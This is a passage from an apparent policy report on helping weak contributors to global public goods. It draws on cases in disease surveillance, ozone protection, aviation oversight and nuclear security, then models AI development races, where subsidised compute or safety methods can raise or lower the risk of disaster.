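| Middle country improves from 3 weeks to 1 | 2.7 weeks | 22.7 |

Measured by the average delay in detection, surveillance is not a weakest-link good. Detecting outbreaks two weeks sooner in the middle country reduces the average as much as detecting them six weeks sooner in the slowest, and a small improvement in the slowest country achieves nothing because another country still detects an exported case first. But when an outbreak doubles every week, most cases occur in the last weeks before detection. Helping the slowest country therefore prevents far more cases than helping the middle one, provided that the help is large enough for the slowest country to detect the outbreak before others do.

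Surveillance therefore looks more like a weaker-link good, at least for diseases that spread fast. Outbreaks are also more likely to start in some countries than others. If one country is three times as likely as another to be the source, the same reduction in delay has three times the expected benefit there. The right recipient is the country where help would prevent the most cases, which may not be the one with the lowest JEE score.

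Sewage testing is another backup. In 2022 laboratories found poliovirus in London's sewage before doctors had found any patient with the disease. Sampling waste water from aircraft could also reveal infections from countries that report nothing. But such tests usually detect only pathogens chosen in advance. A programme that tested only for the common Ebola virus could have missed Bundibugyo, just as the field test did.

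Detection abroad also doesn't stop an outbreak at its source. In July 2026 health workers in the affected region should have been monitoring nearly 97,000 contacts of Ebola patients, according to Africa CDC, but were reaching only about 8,500.

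## Case evidence from ozone protection, aviation safety and nuclear security

The International Health Regulations contain no penalty for a country that ignores them, so donors who want better disease surveillance can offer money but can't threaten much. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phases out ozone-destroying chemicals, uses both money and threats. Aviation safety regulators also use both, helping weak countries but keeping out some of their airlines. The United States had money but very little to threaten with when it paid to secure the former Soviet Union's nuclear weapons.

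### Paying countries to stop destroying ozone

A tonne of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) does the same damage wherever a factory releases it, so ozone protection is closer to a summation good than to a weakest-link good. One country that kept producing CFCs would not have cancelled everyone else's cuts, but a large country with a growing refrigerator industry could have offset much of them. China and India were the obvious candidates, and both stayed outside the treaty until rich countries agreed to pay. In 1990 the treaty's members set up the Multilateral Fund, with $160 million for its first three years and another $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

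Under the neutrality result for summation goods, a gift of ordinary income might have achieved nothing. The Fund therefore pays a developing country's "agreed incremental costs", the extra costs of obeying the treaty compared with carrying on as before.

Suppose a refrigerator factory has to spend $500,000 on new equipment and training to stop using CFCs. Of this, $100,000 is for extra production capacity, which the factory must pay for itself, leaving $400,000. The substitute chemical costs $70,000 a year more than CFCs, but the new process saves $10,000 a year on other materials, so running costs rise by $60,000 a year. The Fund covers such costs only for a limited time. If it covers one year, the incremental cost is $460,000. If a company from a rich country owns 30 per cent of the factory, the Fund deducts 30 per cent and pays $322,000. If the factory had been using 40 tonnes of CFCs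 a year, the grant is about $8 per kilogram, which the Fund compares with a ceiling for that industry.

A factory's owner knows the costs of conversion better than the Multilateral Fund does and gains by exaggerating them. The Fund's staff and technical experts therefore check the figures, and a committee with equal numbers of members from rich and developing countries decides. The committee also refused to pay for converting capacity installed after July 1995, so that companies could not build CFC factories just to collect grants for converting them.

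Most of the Fund's money now goes to agreements that cover a whole industry or country. The Fund pays in instalments and holds back the next one until an independent check shows that the country has met its target. Unwilling recipients require this kind of conditional payment, which was missing from the two-country models. The treaty also addresses free riding among donors by dividing the bill among its members according to the United Nations' scale of contributions. A donor that pays less than its share breaks an agreement, which is more embarrassing than not making a voluntary contribution.

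### What the Fund bought

According to the Multilateral Fund's *Pioneering environmental change*, donors pledged $5.14 billion between 1991 and 2025, of which the Fund approved $4.49 billion for projects and paid out $3.90 billion. The projects ended 510,094 tonnes of production and consumption of ozone-depleting chemicals, weighted by how much ozone each chemical destroys. The Fund therefore paid out about $7,600 per tonne, though adding production to consumption may count some tonnes twice. Developing countries have completely phased out CFCs, and the Fund expects them to phase out HCFCs, the less harmful chemicals that often replaced CFCs, by 2030.

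Countries that used only small amounts received $350 million, less than a tenth of the approved total. This division makes sense for a summation good, where the money should go wherever it removes the most tonnes. It would be odd for a weakest-link good, because many of these countries are poor and have small governments. They have mainly needed capacity building, such as a national ozone office and training for customs officers and refrigeration technicians.

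CFCs and their substitutes also warm the climate, and the Fund claims to have avoided emissions at a cost of $0.07 per tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent, based on an estimate of 51.1 billion tonnes avoided. The Fund also gives a figure of 2.2 billion tonnes, which would put the cost closer to $2 a tonne, which would still be cheap. The larger estimate presumably includes emissions that would have continued year after year.

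IGSD's *Montreal Protocol Is Successfully Tackling Climate Threat After Saving Ozone Layer* (2026), a fact sheet from an institute that campaigns for such treaties, credits the phase-out of these gases with avoiding 0.5–1°C of warming by mid-century. That figure includes the effect of cuts rich countries made at their own expense, which began with consumer boycotts of spray cans in the 1970s. Some of the cuts in developing countries would also have happened without the Fund, because substitutes became cheaper and export markets for CFC products disappeared.

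### Trade limits and a hidden source of CFCs

The Montreal Protocol bans its members from trading in CFCs with non-members, and later from importing products that contain them, such as refrigerators. Each new member made it more costly for the remaining countries to stay out. The threat was credible because members lost little by the bans, which also stopped the CFC industry from moving abroad. Developing countries also had leverage, because the treaty gave them ten extra years to comply and recognised that their compliance would depend on receiving funding.

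Every country eventually joined, which left no outsiders for comparison, so it is hard to tell how much of the treaty's success came from the trade limits and how much from the payments.

Some cheating still occurred after countries joined. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a chemical used in insulating foam, had been rising for several years, although countries were reporting almost no production. Researchers later traced around half of the increase to eastern China, where the foam industry had received grants from the Fund to stop using the chemical. The Chinese government cracked down and emissions fell again. IGSD (2023) notes that atmospheric monitoring exposed the unreported emissions and that the Fund's committee then responded.

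The grant conditions had therefore failed to stop the cheating, and measurements that didn't require the country's permission exposed it. That was partly luck, because monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan happened to be downwind, while large parts of the world have no station nearby. In July 2026 the Fund decided to support pilot projects to improve atmospheric monitoring (Multilateral Fund, *Landmark decisions define the 98th meeting of the Executive Committee*, 2026).

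The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group that investigates environmental crime, sees a possible sign of further trouble. Its *EIA Briefing to the 97th Meeting of the Executive Committee* (2025) points out that developing countries have produced more HCFCs than they consumed in every year since 2014. This doesn't prove cheating. The treaty counts consumption as production plus imports minus exports, so legal exports to richer countries would produce the same gap, though someone should be able to account for those exports.

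The same briefing criticizes the Fund for not spending its money. In 2023 IGSD expected about $300 million to be left over for the 2024–2026 budget, including $246 million from a revised agreement with a recipient. Evidently the Fund was not short of donor money in those years. It may have spent slowly out of caution, since a committee checks every cost. In 2025 the Fund approved $138.2 million for projects in 101 countries, of which the Multilateral Fund's *2025* (2025) assigns $57.8 million to HCFCs and $52.6 million to HFCs. HFCs don't harm the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases, so the Fund now also pays for another summation good. Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2026) reports that the members discussed funding for 2027–2029 in July 2026 and will continue in November.

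### Auditing aviation authorities

In civil aviation, the weak contributor is often a government that lacks the staff or the will to license pilots, inspect aircraft and ground them if necessary. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, has audited governments' oversight since 1999. Its auditors use a list of questions (790 in the edition used until 2025), and a government's score is the percentage of applicable questions with satisfactory answers.

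ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme* gives results for 159 countries, whose average score rose from 62.5 per cent in 2014 to 68.7 per cent in 2024. The two African regions started with the lowest scores and gained the most. The table shows scores for four of the eight parts of the audit, in per cent.

| | World, 2014 → 2024 | Eastern and Southern Africa | Western and Central Africa |
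|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation law | 73.9 → 78.3 | 58.8 → 73.5 | 67.9 → 82.6 |
| Qualified technical staff | 48.5 → 63.2 | 31.3 → 59.8 | 34.5 → 61.0 |
| Surveillance of airlines and others | 58.6 → 63.1 | 33.7 → 46.4 | 34.5 → 48.5 |
| Resolving safety problems | 55.1 → 57.1 | 24.0 → 37.6 | 28.5 → 35.7 |

Scores for staff improved far more than scores for the work the staff are supposed to do. Outsiders can train inspectors and help draft a law, but only the government can order its own national airline to stop flying. The gap in scores may close as new inspectors gain experience, or the remaining weakness may be one that training doesn't fix.

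ICAO takes repeat audits as evidence that the programme works. Scores rose in 50 cases, by an average of 20.8 points, and fell in 39 cases, by an average of 15.3. The overall gain is modest, and part of it could be a statistical effect, because ICAO chooses which countries to audit partly by their earlier results. A country that did unusually badly once will tend to do better next time even without help.

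Some of the weakest contributors are missing from the figures. ICAO has never audited Somalia, South Sudan, Yemen, Dominica, Kiribati or Tuvalu, and has reviewed only documents for Afghanistan and Iraq. Auditors also find problems faster than governments fix them. According to ICAO's *USOAP Insight* (2026), the audit programme identified 2,862 deficiencies in 2025 and closed 985.

A small country may never have enough work to justify employing all its own aviation inspectors, but it can share them with its neighbours through a regional safety organisation. This looks like a sensible form of capacity building because it permanently lowers the cost of oversight. ICAO now assesses these organisations so that governments know which tasks they can safely delegate, but the assessments are voluntary and ICAO charges for them.

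Annual accident figures vary too much to show whether any of this makes flying safer. The Flight Safety Foundation reports that the worldwide rate of fatal accidents fell from 0.27 per million departures in 2024 to 0.11 in 2025, but deaths rose from 296 to 387. A single crash in Ahmedabad caused 260 of the 2025 deaths. Over the longer term, ICAO shows that fatal accidents have fallen well below the number that 1975–1999 rates would have produced with today's traffic. It acknowledges that better technology also contributed.

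### Keeping airlines out

In addition to using ICAO's audits, the United States has run its own assessment programme since 1992 through the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The programme judges a country's ability to oversee its airlines, not the airlines themselves, according to the FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program*. Category 1 means the country meets ICAO's standards, and Category 2 means it doesn't. When the FAA put Costa Rica in Category 2 in 2019, Costa Rican airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but not add new ones, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's *FAA Downgrades Costa Rica’s IASA Rating* (2019).

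India was downgraded in 2014 after years of consultations. Pillsbury's *India's Aviation Safety Rating Downgrade*, a law firm's analysis, explains that Indian airlines could no longer add flights or aircraft on American routes, and that American airlines could no longer sell seats on Indian flights under their own flight numbers. India regained Category 1 about 14 months later. This speed suggests that India could have fixed the problems earlier but lacked a strong enough reason to. But the consultations may have prepared much of the work, so the downgrade may not be the only reason India recovered quickly.

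The European Union goes further and bans airlines outright. The European Commission decides which airlines to ban after advice from a committee that usually meets two or three times a year, according to its *EU Air Safety List*. Much of the evidence comes from inspections of aircraft that land in Europe, according to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. European regulators can therefore check directly how well foreign airlines maintain their aircraft, as long as those airlines fly to Europe.

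At the end of 2017 the EU blacklist held 178 airlines, 172 of them from 16 countries with poor oversight (Flight Safety Foundation, 2017). In July 2026 it held 154, and 16 countries were again judged to lack proper oversight (AirlineRatings, *What airlines are on the EU blacklist and what is means*). Some countries have left the list and others have joined it, but there is little sign that bans, or the assistance that comes with them, are emptying it.

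The EU's aviation safety agency gave Angola technical assistance and made recommendations in December 2020. When the European Commission later asked what Angola had done about them, the country's regulator didn't supply the information, and in July 2025 it sent a plan to reorganise itself. The Commission could not tell from this on what basis Angola was certifying its airlines. Angola may have been hiding a failure to act, or its regulator may have been too weak to document its work. The Commission couldn't tell which from Brussels, and in a similar case it planned a visit to Armenia to check.

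Blacklisting a country's airlines takes business away from an aviation industry whose regulator may already be short of money, just as fining an islander who has no savings leaves less to spend on the dyke. *The Economic Impacts of Air Safety Rating Downgrade for Malaysia* estimates the damage from Malaysia's 2019 downgrade, including the damage to industries that supply the airlines. The European Commission (2019) concluded from its own evaluation that the benefits of its list outweigh the costs, but it also recommended more technical cooperation.

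Studies that separate the effect of help from that of restriction are hard to find. The Malaysian study measures economic harm, not whether flying became safer. A useful study would compare how soon equally weak countries recover from a downgrade with and without assistance. Its results would still be difficult to interpret, because donors tend to help governments that are already trying to improve.

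### Paying to dismantle a former enemy's weapons

When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, its successor states inherited about 30,000 nuclear weapons and could barely pay the soldiers guarding them. Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar persuaded Congress to let the Pentagon spend $400 million on helping these states. This became the Cooperative Threat Reduction programme, which paid to cut up missiles, move warheads to safer places and install better fences and alarms at storage sites. Most of the help came in kind, as equipment and contractors' work.

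The Pentagon kept a running tally of the results. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation reproduces the last version, from May 2013.

| | Total around 1994 | Eliminated by May 2013 | Target for 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warheads (deactivated) | 13,300 | 7,616 | 9,265 |
| Intercontinental missiles | 1,473 | 926 | 1,288 |
| Missile silos | 831 | 498 | 652 |
| Mobile missile launchers | 442 | 197 | 359 |
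| Bombers | 233 | 155 | 155 |

Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus gave up all the nuclear weapons on their territory with help from the US Cooperative Threat Reduction programme. The programme also improved security at 24 warhead storage sites, replaced paper warhead inventories with electronic ones and found civilian work for more than 22,000 former weapons scientists, according to the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which ran much of it. The Congressional Research Service's *Nonproliferation and Threat Reduction Assistance* puts the US government's 2013 request for all such work in the former Soviet states at around $880 million, including $519.1 million for the Pentagon's programme. The total was a small fraction of one per cent of US defence spending.

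The tally adds up weapons, as though safety were a summation good. That may be a fair measure of the risk of deliberate war between the two countries. But a thief will look for the store with the worst guards, and destroying a thousand missiles elsewhere makes that store no safer. For preventing theft, the 24 upgraded sites probably matter more than the missiles, although that number doesn't measure how well the weakest remaining site was guarded. A "deactivated" warhead had been taken off its missile or bomber, but not necessarily dismantled. American inspectors could watch Russians cutting up missiles, but Russia did not let them watch warheads being taken apart.

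### Did the aid free money for weapons?

As in the two-country model, in-kind aid frees only the money the recipient would have spent on the same work. If Russia would have spent $30 million on dismantling submarines and the United States does $100 million worth of the work, Russia saves only $30 million. Critics in Congress feared that every dollar spent on scrapping Russia's old missiles freed another dollar for new ones, but that would be true only if Russia would otherwise have paid for all of the work.

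Without American aid, Russia would probably have spent little on many of these jobs in the 1990s because it was so short of money. But a treaty required it to scrap some of its missiles, and it would have had to find the money for that. The amount of Russian money that American aid could free for other uses must have grown as the Russian economy recovered.

In 1999 the General Accounting Office, which checks federal spending for Congress, examined an Energy Department scheme that gave civilian research to weapons scientists in the former Soviet Union. It found that some of them were still working on Russian weapons while they received the money. Little more than a third of the spending had reached institutes in the former Soviet Union, because most of it had gone to American laboratories and companies. Paying scientists who still work part-time on weapons may be reasonable if the aim is to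 stop them from selling secrets abroad, but it is a poor way to shrink a weapons programme.

The United States built a plant in Siberia, for roughly $95 million, to dispose of rocket fuel from dismantled missiles. The Pentagon's inspector general reported in 2002 that Russia had used the fuel to launch satellites by the time the plant was ready. The United States had never obtained a binding promise that Russia would supply the fuel. It had paid to solve a problem that Russia could solve profitably by itself, although nobody turned the grant into weapons.

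Russia had never been fully willing to take part. WAMC's *Russia To Go It Alone On Nuke Disarmament* (2012) recounts that Russian officials resisted or threatened to withdraw at many points. In October 2012 Russia announced that it would not renew the agreement on its existing terms, and a narrower one replaced it in 2013. Roll Call's *Russia Ends U.S. Nuclear Security Treaty, Blames Politics* (2015) reports that in December 2014, nine months after Russia annexed Crimea, Russian officials told their American counterparts that the state nuclear company Rosatom would accept no more help with security at a number of sites.

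The Stimson Center, a research institute in Washington, thought the programme had been possible "only when Moscow was a supplicant". On this view, its success depended on a weakness that the Russian government was bound to want to overcome. Vladimir Dvorkin, a retired Russian general, was a little more hopeful, writing in *Brief Commentary on the Termination of the Nunn-Lugar Program* (2015) that crises don't last forever and that people might one day see a use for such a programme again. Russia could by then afford to guard its own weapons, but it is much harder for outsiders to know whether it has maintained the equipment the United States installed.

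### Locks for a rival's weapons

A government may want to make a rival's weapons safer even while preparing to fight it. A permissive action link, for example, is a lock inside a nuclear weapon that prevents anyone from arming it without a code. If a rogue Soviet officer had fired a missile at Chicago, the United States would have suffered as much as the Soviet leadership, and probably more, so Americans had an interest in better locks on Soviet missiles.

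The United States began fitting these locks to its nuclear weapons in Europe in the early 1960s. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's chief lawyer, described them in a public speech in Michigan, partly so that the Soviet Union would hear of them and adopt them too. He shared the idea but not the design. Sharing the idea cost almost nothing, and Soviet engineers could work out the rest themselves.

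Handing over an actual lock, or detailed knowledge of how to build one, is much more delicate. The lock has to be deep inside the weapon, where a thief can't bypass it, so the donor has to reveal something about the weapon to explain how the lock fits. The recipient has to reveal where its own weapons are vulnerable, and may also suspect that the lock contains a hidden switch the donor could use to disable them.

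In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding compares cases involving the Soviet Union, Russia, China and Pakistan to explain why the United States shared nuclear safety and security technology in some and withheld it in others, although it stood to gain from safer weapons in all of them. He argues that sharing simple technologies takes little more than a decision by political leaders, whereas sharing complex ones also depends on relations between the two countries' scientists.

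Complex technologies involve tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice and can't fully write down. An engineer may know from experience which part of a lock on a nuclear weapon is likely to fail after years in storage, or how to test the lock without damaging the weapon. People pass on such knowledge by working together and asking each other questions, but the more freely they talk, the greater the risk that one of them reveals a military secret. Experts who already know and trust each other can judge what is safe to discuss and persuade their governments to allow it. Without such relationships, a government has good reason to refuse, even if it would like a rival's weapons to be safer.

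Russian and American weapons scientists began working together before the Soviet Union broke up, and by the mid-1990s they were jointly improving the protection of Russian nuclear material. China's scientists had fewer years of contact with their American counterparts. Siegfried Hecker directed the Los Alamos weapons laboratory when American and Chinese laboratories began to cooperate in the 1990s. In *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026), he describes China as a latecomer to nuclear science and security that was eager to learn. China asked for help with permissive action links in that period, but the United States refused. At the end of the decade, accusations that China had stolen American warhead designs stopped most of the laboratories' cooperation.

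The United States gave Pakistan limited help with securing its nuclear weapons. David Sanger and William Broad reported in the *New York Times* in 2007 that it had spent almost $100 million on this. The money bought helicopters, night-vision equipment, fences and training, all of which Americans could provide without seeing a warhead. The programme did not include locks for the warheads. American lawyers doubted that the law allowed the United States to share them with a country outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and Pakistanis feared that the locks would contain a hidden kill switch.

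Ding's explanation fits these cases well, but there are few of them and all have the same donor. Russia in the 1990s was also poorer and friendlier than China, and raised greater fears of weapons theft. Trust between scientists may have resulted partly from better relations between governments. The Pakistani case could also be explained mainly by law. The cases are more persuasive about the mechanism, since it is hard to see how one country could teach another to build a reliable lock without extended contact between their engineers.

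If Ding is right, a donor has to build these relationships before it needs them. One attempt was the joint nuclear security centre that China and the United States opened near Beijing in 2016. According to NTI (2026), an organisation that works to reduce nuclear risks, rivalry has since derailed official engagement between the two countries, though experts from both met at the centre in July 2026 for unofficial talks. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) applies the example of the locks to AI, and considers talks about risk management or incident reporting safer than technical help.

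### What happened when Russia stopped cooperating

Russia has been an unwilling or non-compliant party in ozone protection, nuclear security and aviation, which allows a rough comparison. In 1995 it told the other members of the Montreal Protocol that it couldn't stop making CFCs by 1996, the deadline for industrialised countries. It didn't qualify for the protocol's Multilateral Fund, but other international funds and a group of donor governments offered to pay to close its CFC factories. At the same time, the protocol's members restricted where Russia could export CFCs. Russia stopped making them in 2000.

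In nuclear security, the United States could put pressure on Russia only by cutting off aid, and Russia wanted the aid to end anyway. Ending it would also have hurt the United States, as Jayaraman and Kanbur's model predicts for a donor that depends on the recipient's contribution.

The aviation case shows that exclusion may achieve little against a country that can comply but doesn't want to. After Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022, sanctions cut its airlines off from foreign leasing companies, parts and maintenance. According to AirlineRatings, Russia put hundreds of foreign-owned jets on its own register and let airlines keep flying them without valid certificates of airworthiness. The EU added 22 Russian airlines to its safety list. This protects Europeans, but not passengers inside Russia, who still fly on the same aircraft. The listing also gave Russia hardly any new reason to change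 course, because sanctions had already shut those airlines out of Europe.

The design of each regime can't explain all the difference. Closing a few chemical factories asked much less of Russia than letting American experts into nuclear sites, and Russia was poorer in the 1990s than it was later. Still, the ozone treaty had two advantages. Russia could lose something by refusing and gain something by agreeing, and the other members could check the result without relying entirely on Russian permission, because CFCs can be measured in the air. When Rosatom turned the Americans away, the United States lost both its aid programme and its best source of information about the sites.

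European inspectors can examine any foreign aircraft that lands in Europe, but not one that flies only between two African cities. The FAA's threat to downgrade a country to Category 2 has a similar limit. It can put pressure on India or Malaysia, whose airlines want American passengers. But a country whose airlines fly nowhere near the United States loses almost nothing from a downgrade, and it may well be among those with the weakest oversight.

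## Models of AI competition: who should receive safety assistance

A badly maintained aircraft endangers mainly the people on board, so a country can protect its residents fairly well by keeping unsafe airlines out. A serious accident with an advanced AI system might harm people everywhere, including the staff and customers of more careful developers. The least careful developer therefore looks like the lowest dyke on Anarchia, though the comparison fits only some of the ways AI could cause harm. A developer that receives help may also use it to compete harder.

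### Which rule fits which hazard

| Hazard or good | Aggregation rule | Whose improvement matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Someone misuses the least guarded model | Weakest-link, among models capable enough for the purpose | The least guarded of those models |
| Any developer may cause a disaster | Product of all developers' chances of avoiding one | Usually the least safe developer |
| Only the winner of a race may cause a disaster | Average of those chances, weighted by each developer's chance of winning | Usually the likely winner |
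| Safety knowledge that anyone can use once found | Best-shot | The group most likely to find it |

*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) applies all three basic rules to AI safety. It classes common standards for assessing safety as combined effort, basic safety capabilities and monitoring in every jurisdiction as weakest-link, and breakthroughs in methods such as formal verification (mathematical proof that a system meets its specification) as best-shot. It recommends no particular policy. The classification is useful but open to dispute. For example, the paper discusses developers moving to places with lax rules under combined effort, but a single lax jurisdiction that attracts everyone's riskiest work looks more like a weakest link.

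For misuse, the weakest-link rule applies only to models capable enough to help the attacker. Suppose three AI models have capability scores of 9, 7 and 4, and their safeguards block 99, 90 and 20 per cent of attempts to plan a certain attack. If the attack requires a score of at least 6, the attacker will choose the second model because the third is too weak, so improving the third model's safeguards would not yet reduce the risk. If a donor's assistance raises the third model's capability to 6 and its safeguards to 50 per cent, the attacker will switch to it, and everyone will be less safe than before.

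Discovering a safety method is a best-shot good, because only one research group needs to succeed. The method then reduces risk only at the developers that apply it, just as a vaccine still has to be given to people after it is developed. A donor could sensibly fund the strongest research group to find a method and then pay the weakest developers to use it.

### An accident anywhere or only at the winner

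Suppose three developers are racing to build a very powerful system. Their chances of winning are 0.60, 0.35 and 0.05, and their chances of avoiding causing a disaster are 0.99, 0.95 and 0.70. If any of them can cause the disaster and their accidents are independent, the chance that there is no disaster is 0.99 × 0.95 × 0.70, or 0.658. If only the winner can cause it, the chance is 0.60 × 0.99 + 0.35 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.70, or about 0.962.

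| Change | Joint safety if any developer can cause a disaster | Joint safety if only the winner can |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.658 | 0.9615 |
| First developer rises from 0.99 to 1.00 | 0.665 | 0.9675 |
| Last developer rises from 0.70 to 0.80 | 0.752 | 0.9665 |
| The same, but its chance of winning also rises to 0.10, at the first developer's expense | 0.752 | 0.957 |
| Last developer gives up | 0.941 | 0.975 |

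When any developer can cause the disaster, helping the last one is clearly better. When only the winner can cause it, raising the leader's safety by 0.01 does slightly more good than raising the last developer's by 0.10. Assistance that also doubles the last developer's chance of winning makes the world less safe, even though that developer becomes safer. Under either rule, persuading the last developer to drop out is better than helping it.

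The 0.658 figure assumes that accidents are independent. If the same hidden flaws threatened every developer, so that any flaw that caused an accident at a safer developer also caused one at the less safe ones, joint safety would be 0.70. It would then be a strict weakest-link good, and raising the leader's safety to 1.00 would not increase it.

These sums also hold each developer's safety fixed, whereas a developer under pressure may cut corners. In a race model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, whose equations Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, set out, a firm's speed is its capability minus its level of safety, the fastest firm wins, and only the winner can cause a disaster. If the firms know each other's capabilities, the winner chooses

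safety = (its lead in capability over the second firm) ÷ enmity, up to a maximum of 1

Enmity runs from 0 to 1 and measures how bad losing the race is for a firm, compared with a disaster. Suppose it is 0.5 and the two best firms have capabilities of 0.9 and 0.6. The lead is 0.3, so the winner's safety is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. If a donor raises the second firm's capability to 0.8, the lead shrinks to 0.1 and the winner's safety falls to 0.1/0.5 = 0.2.

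A promise to share the prize increases the winner's safety. Bova and his co-authors studied a pledge by all the firms to give part of the winner's profits to good causes. If the firms pledge half, and value the causes as highly as their own profits, enmity halves and the winner's safety rises from 0.2 to 0.4.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives some support to the other side. Participants who were behind in a race chose the unsafe option more readily, so helping a laggard catch up might make the laggard more careful, even if it makes the leader less so. Whether that is a good trade again depends on whose accidents matter. All these arguments also assume that winning is worth a lot. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) points out that companies that enter a market late sometimes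 do better than the pioneer. If that is true of AI, developers have less reason to hurry.

### How a subsidy can feed the race

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, study the most obvious form of help, cheaper computing power. Each developer buys compute and divides it between safety, x, and performance, y. Its performance p and safety s are

p = B · y^β

s = A · x^α · p^(−θ)

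A and B measure how productive the developer is at safety and at performance, while α and β describe how quickly each grows with compute. (A and α mean something different in the models of foreign aid.) The number s is the odds against the developer causing a disaster, so an s of 19 means a 95 per cent chance of avoiding one.

The parameter θ measures the trade-off between safety and performance. If θ is 2, a system with 10 per cent more performance has about 17 per cent lower safety odds for the same safety compute. If θ is zero, performance does not affect safety, and if θ is negative, higher-performing systems are easier to make safe. Self-driving cars may have a low θ, because few people would buy one that performed well but crashed.

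A developer's chance of winning, q, is its share of the total performance. Writing σ for the chance that nobody causes a disaster, d for what a disaster costs the developer and r for the price of compute, its expected payoff when any developer can cause a disaster is

σ · q − (1 − σ) · d − r · (x + y)

If a developer doubles both its safety compute and its performance compute, its safety odds change by a factor of 2^(α − θβ). Suppose α and β are both one half and the odds start at 19 to 1. When θ is 0.5, doubling both raises the odds to about 23 to 1. When θ is 2, the odds fall to about 13 to 1. At that value, a developer that doubles its performance compute needs four times as much safety compute to stay as safe as before.

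Jensen and his co-authors find that for identical developers, a higher price of compute increases safety if and only if

θ > α/β

Under the same condition, a subsidy for everyone reduces safety. The result holds whether any developer or only the winner can cause a disaster.

To see the size of the effect, suppose there are two identical developers, α and β are one half, θ is 2, and each developer loses as much in a disaster as the prize is worth. Either can cause the disaster, and without help each has a 5 per cent chance of doing so. Solving the model for these values gives the following percentages.

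| Help | Recipient's chance of causing a disaster | Rival's chance | Chance that at least one does |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0 | 5.0 | 9.8 |
| Half-price compute for both | 5.5 | 5.5 | 10.8 |
| Half-price compute for one | 5.3 | 5.1 | 10.1 |
| Compute at a twentieth of the price for one | 5.2 | 4.7 | 9.7 |
| A method that doubles what one gets from its safety compute | 3.8 | 5.1 | 8.7 |

When one developer gets compute at half price, it more than doubles its safety compute. But it also uses about 60 per cent more compute for performance, which makes the system so much harder to control that its safety falls. A donor that checked only the recipient's safety compute would wrongly conclude that the programme had worked. In the two-country models, by contrast, even a recipient that spent little of the money on the public good didn't reduce it.

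A large enough subsidy to a single developer does increase safety, because the rival gives up trying to keep pace and the recipient can then concentrate on safety. Jensen and his co-authors find that such a subsidy can bring the chance of avoiding a disaster as close to 1 as the donor likes. In this example, however, the discount has to reach about 94 per cent just to bring the total risk back to where it started, and halving the risk requires cutting the price to about one five-thousandth of its normal level. The result also requires a fixed prize. If a developer values extra performance for its own sake, it will keep pursuing performance even without a close rival.

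### Sharing methods instead of compute

The last row of the table is closer to what people usually mean by capacity building. The new safety method would have reduced the recipient's chance of causing a disaster to 2.6 per cent if the recipient had kept its safety and performance compute unchanged. Instead, the recipient cuts its safety compute by about a fifth and increases its performance compute by about a third, so the chance falls only to 3.8 per cent. Help with safety methods is still far better than cheap compute in this example.

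Safety assistance works less well if the method provided also improves performance. With θ at 2, a method that doubles A but raises B by 41 per cent leaves a developer no safer for a given division of compute. Blomquist and her co-authors call this entanglement the "safety-capability paradox". They think tests, monitoring for harmful content, incident response and shutdown mechanisms are among the safety work that donors can separate from capabilities. They consider research on alignment (making a system pursue what its developers intend) and on supervising very capable systems much harder to separate. On this view, the help that is easiest to give safely is fairly basic, and a laggard may need alignment and supervision research as its systems improve.

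A market can also reward safety directly. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a company that sells access to an AI model to other firms, which bear costs if the model is unsafe and will pay more for a safer one. In this setting, subsidies raise both safety investment and profits, but they require public money. Audits and fines also raise investment and don't require such funding, but they reduce profits and may slow adoption. The subsidy result depends on customers noticing safety and paying for it, so it applies less well to a disaster that would mostly hurt people who never bought the product.

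### Whom to subsidise

Jensen and his co-authors compared giving half-price compute to one developer, the other or both, when one had twice the other's B and so was better at turning compute into performance. They found that the better recipient depends on both θ and the aggregation rule.

If any developer can cause a disaster and θ is low, the less productive developer is the better recipient of safety assistance. Both developers are willing to invest in safety, and helping the leader would widen the gap and push the laggard to cut corners. If θ is high, both are reluctant to invest in safety. Subsidising the leader relieves some of the pressure on it, but the laggard would still cut corners if subsidised. At the highest values of θ tested, the best policy was to subsidise neither.

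If only the winner can cause a disaster, the more productive developer is the better recipient whenever θ is above −1. This would reverse only if better performance made safety much easier. The case for giving compute to a less productive developer therefore depends on both a weak trade-off between safety and performance and a disaster that any developer can cause. Nobody has measured θ for the most advanced systems.

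An alternative is to subsidise the more cautious developer. Jensen and his co-authors find that this improves safety if only the winner can cause a disaster and the rival thinks that safety is almost trivially easy. If the two differ only moderately, the subsidy often lowers safety, because the less cautious developer responds by taking more risks and the cautious one may not be able to make up for that. When developers differ in how much they would lose from a disaster, it is often better to subsidise the one with less to lose, because the other will not sacrifice as much safety to keep up.

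These findings come from solving the model by computer for many combinations of values. They have not been proved, so they might have exceptions. They also depend on how performance affects the chance of winning. In this model, a developer with twice its rival's performance is twice as likely to win. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, find that races are usually more dangerous if a small lead makes victory much more likely. In such races, a subsidy that creates or closes a small lead would presumably also matter more.

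The model's most important omission is a condition on the subsidy. The recipient can use the cheap compute as it likes, as with an income transfer. Jensen and his co-authors suggest studying contracts that give a developer a discount in return for a promised level of safety. The Multilateral Fund pays only after an independent check, which would be a natural template for these contracts, but tonnes of CFCs are much easier to measure than safety.

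### Technology in return for staying out

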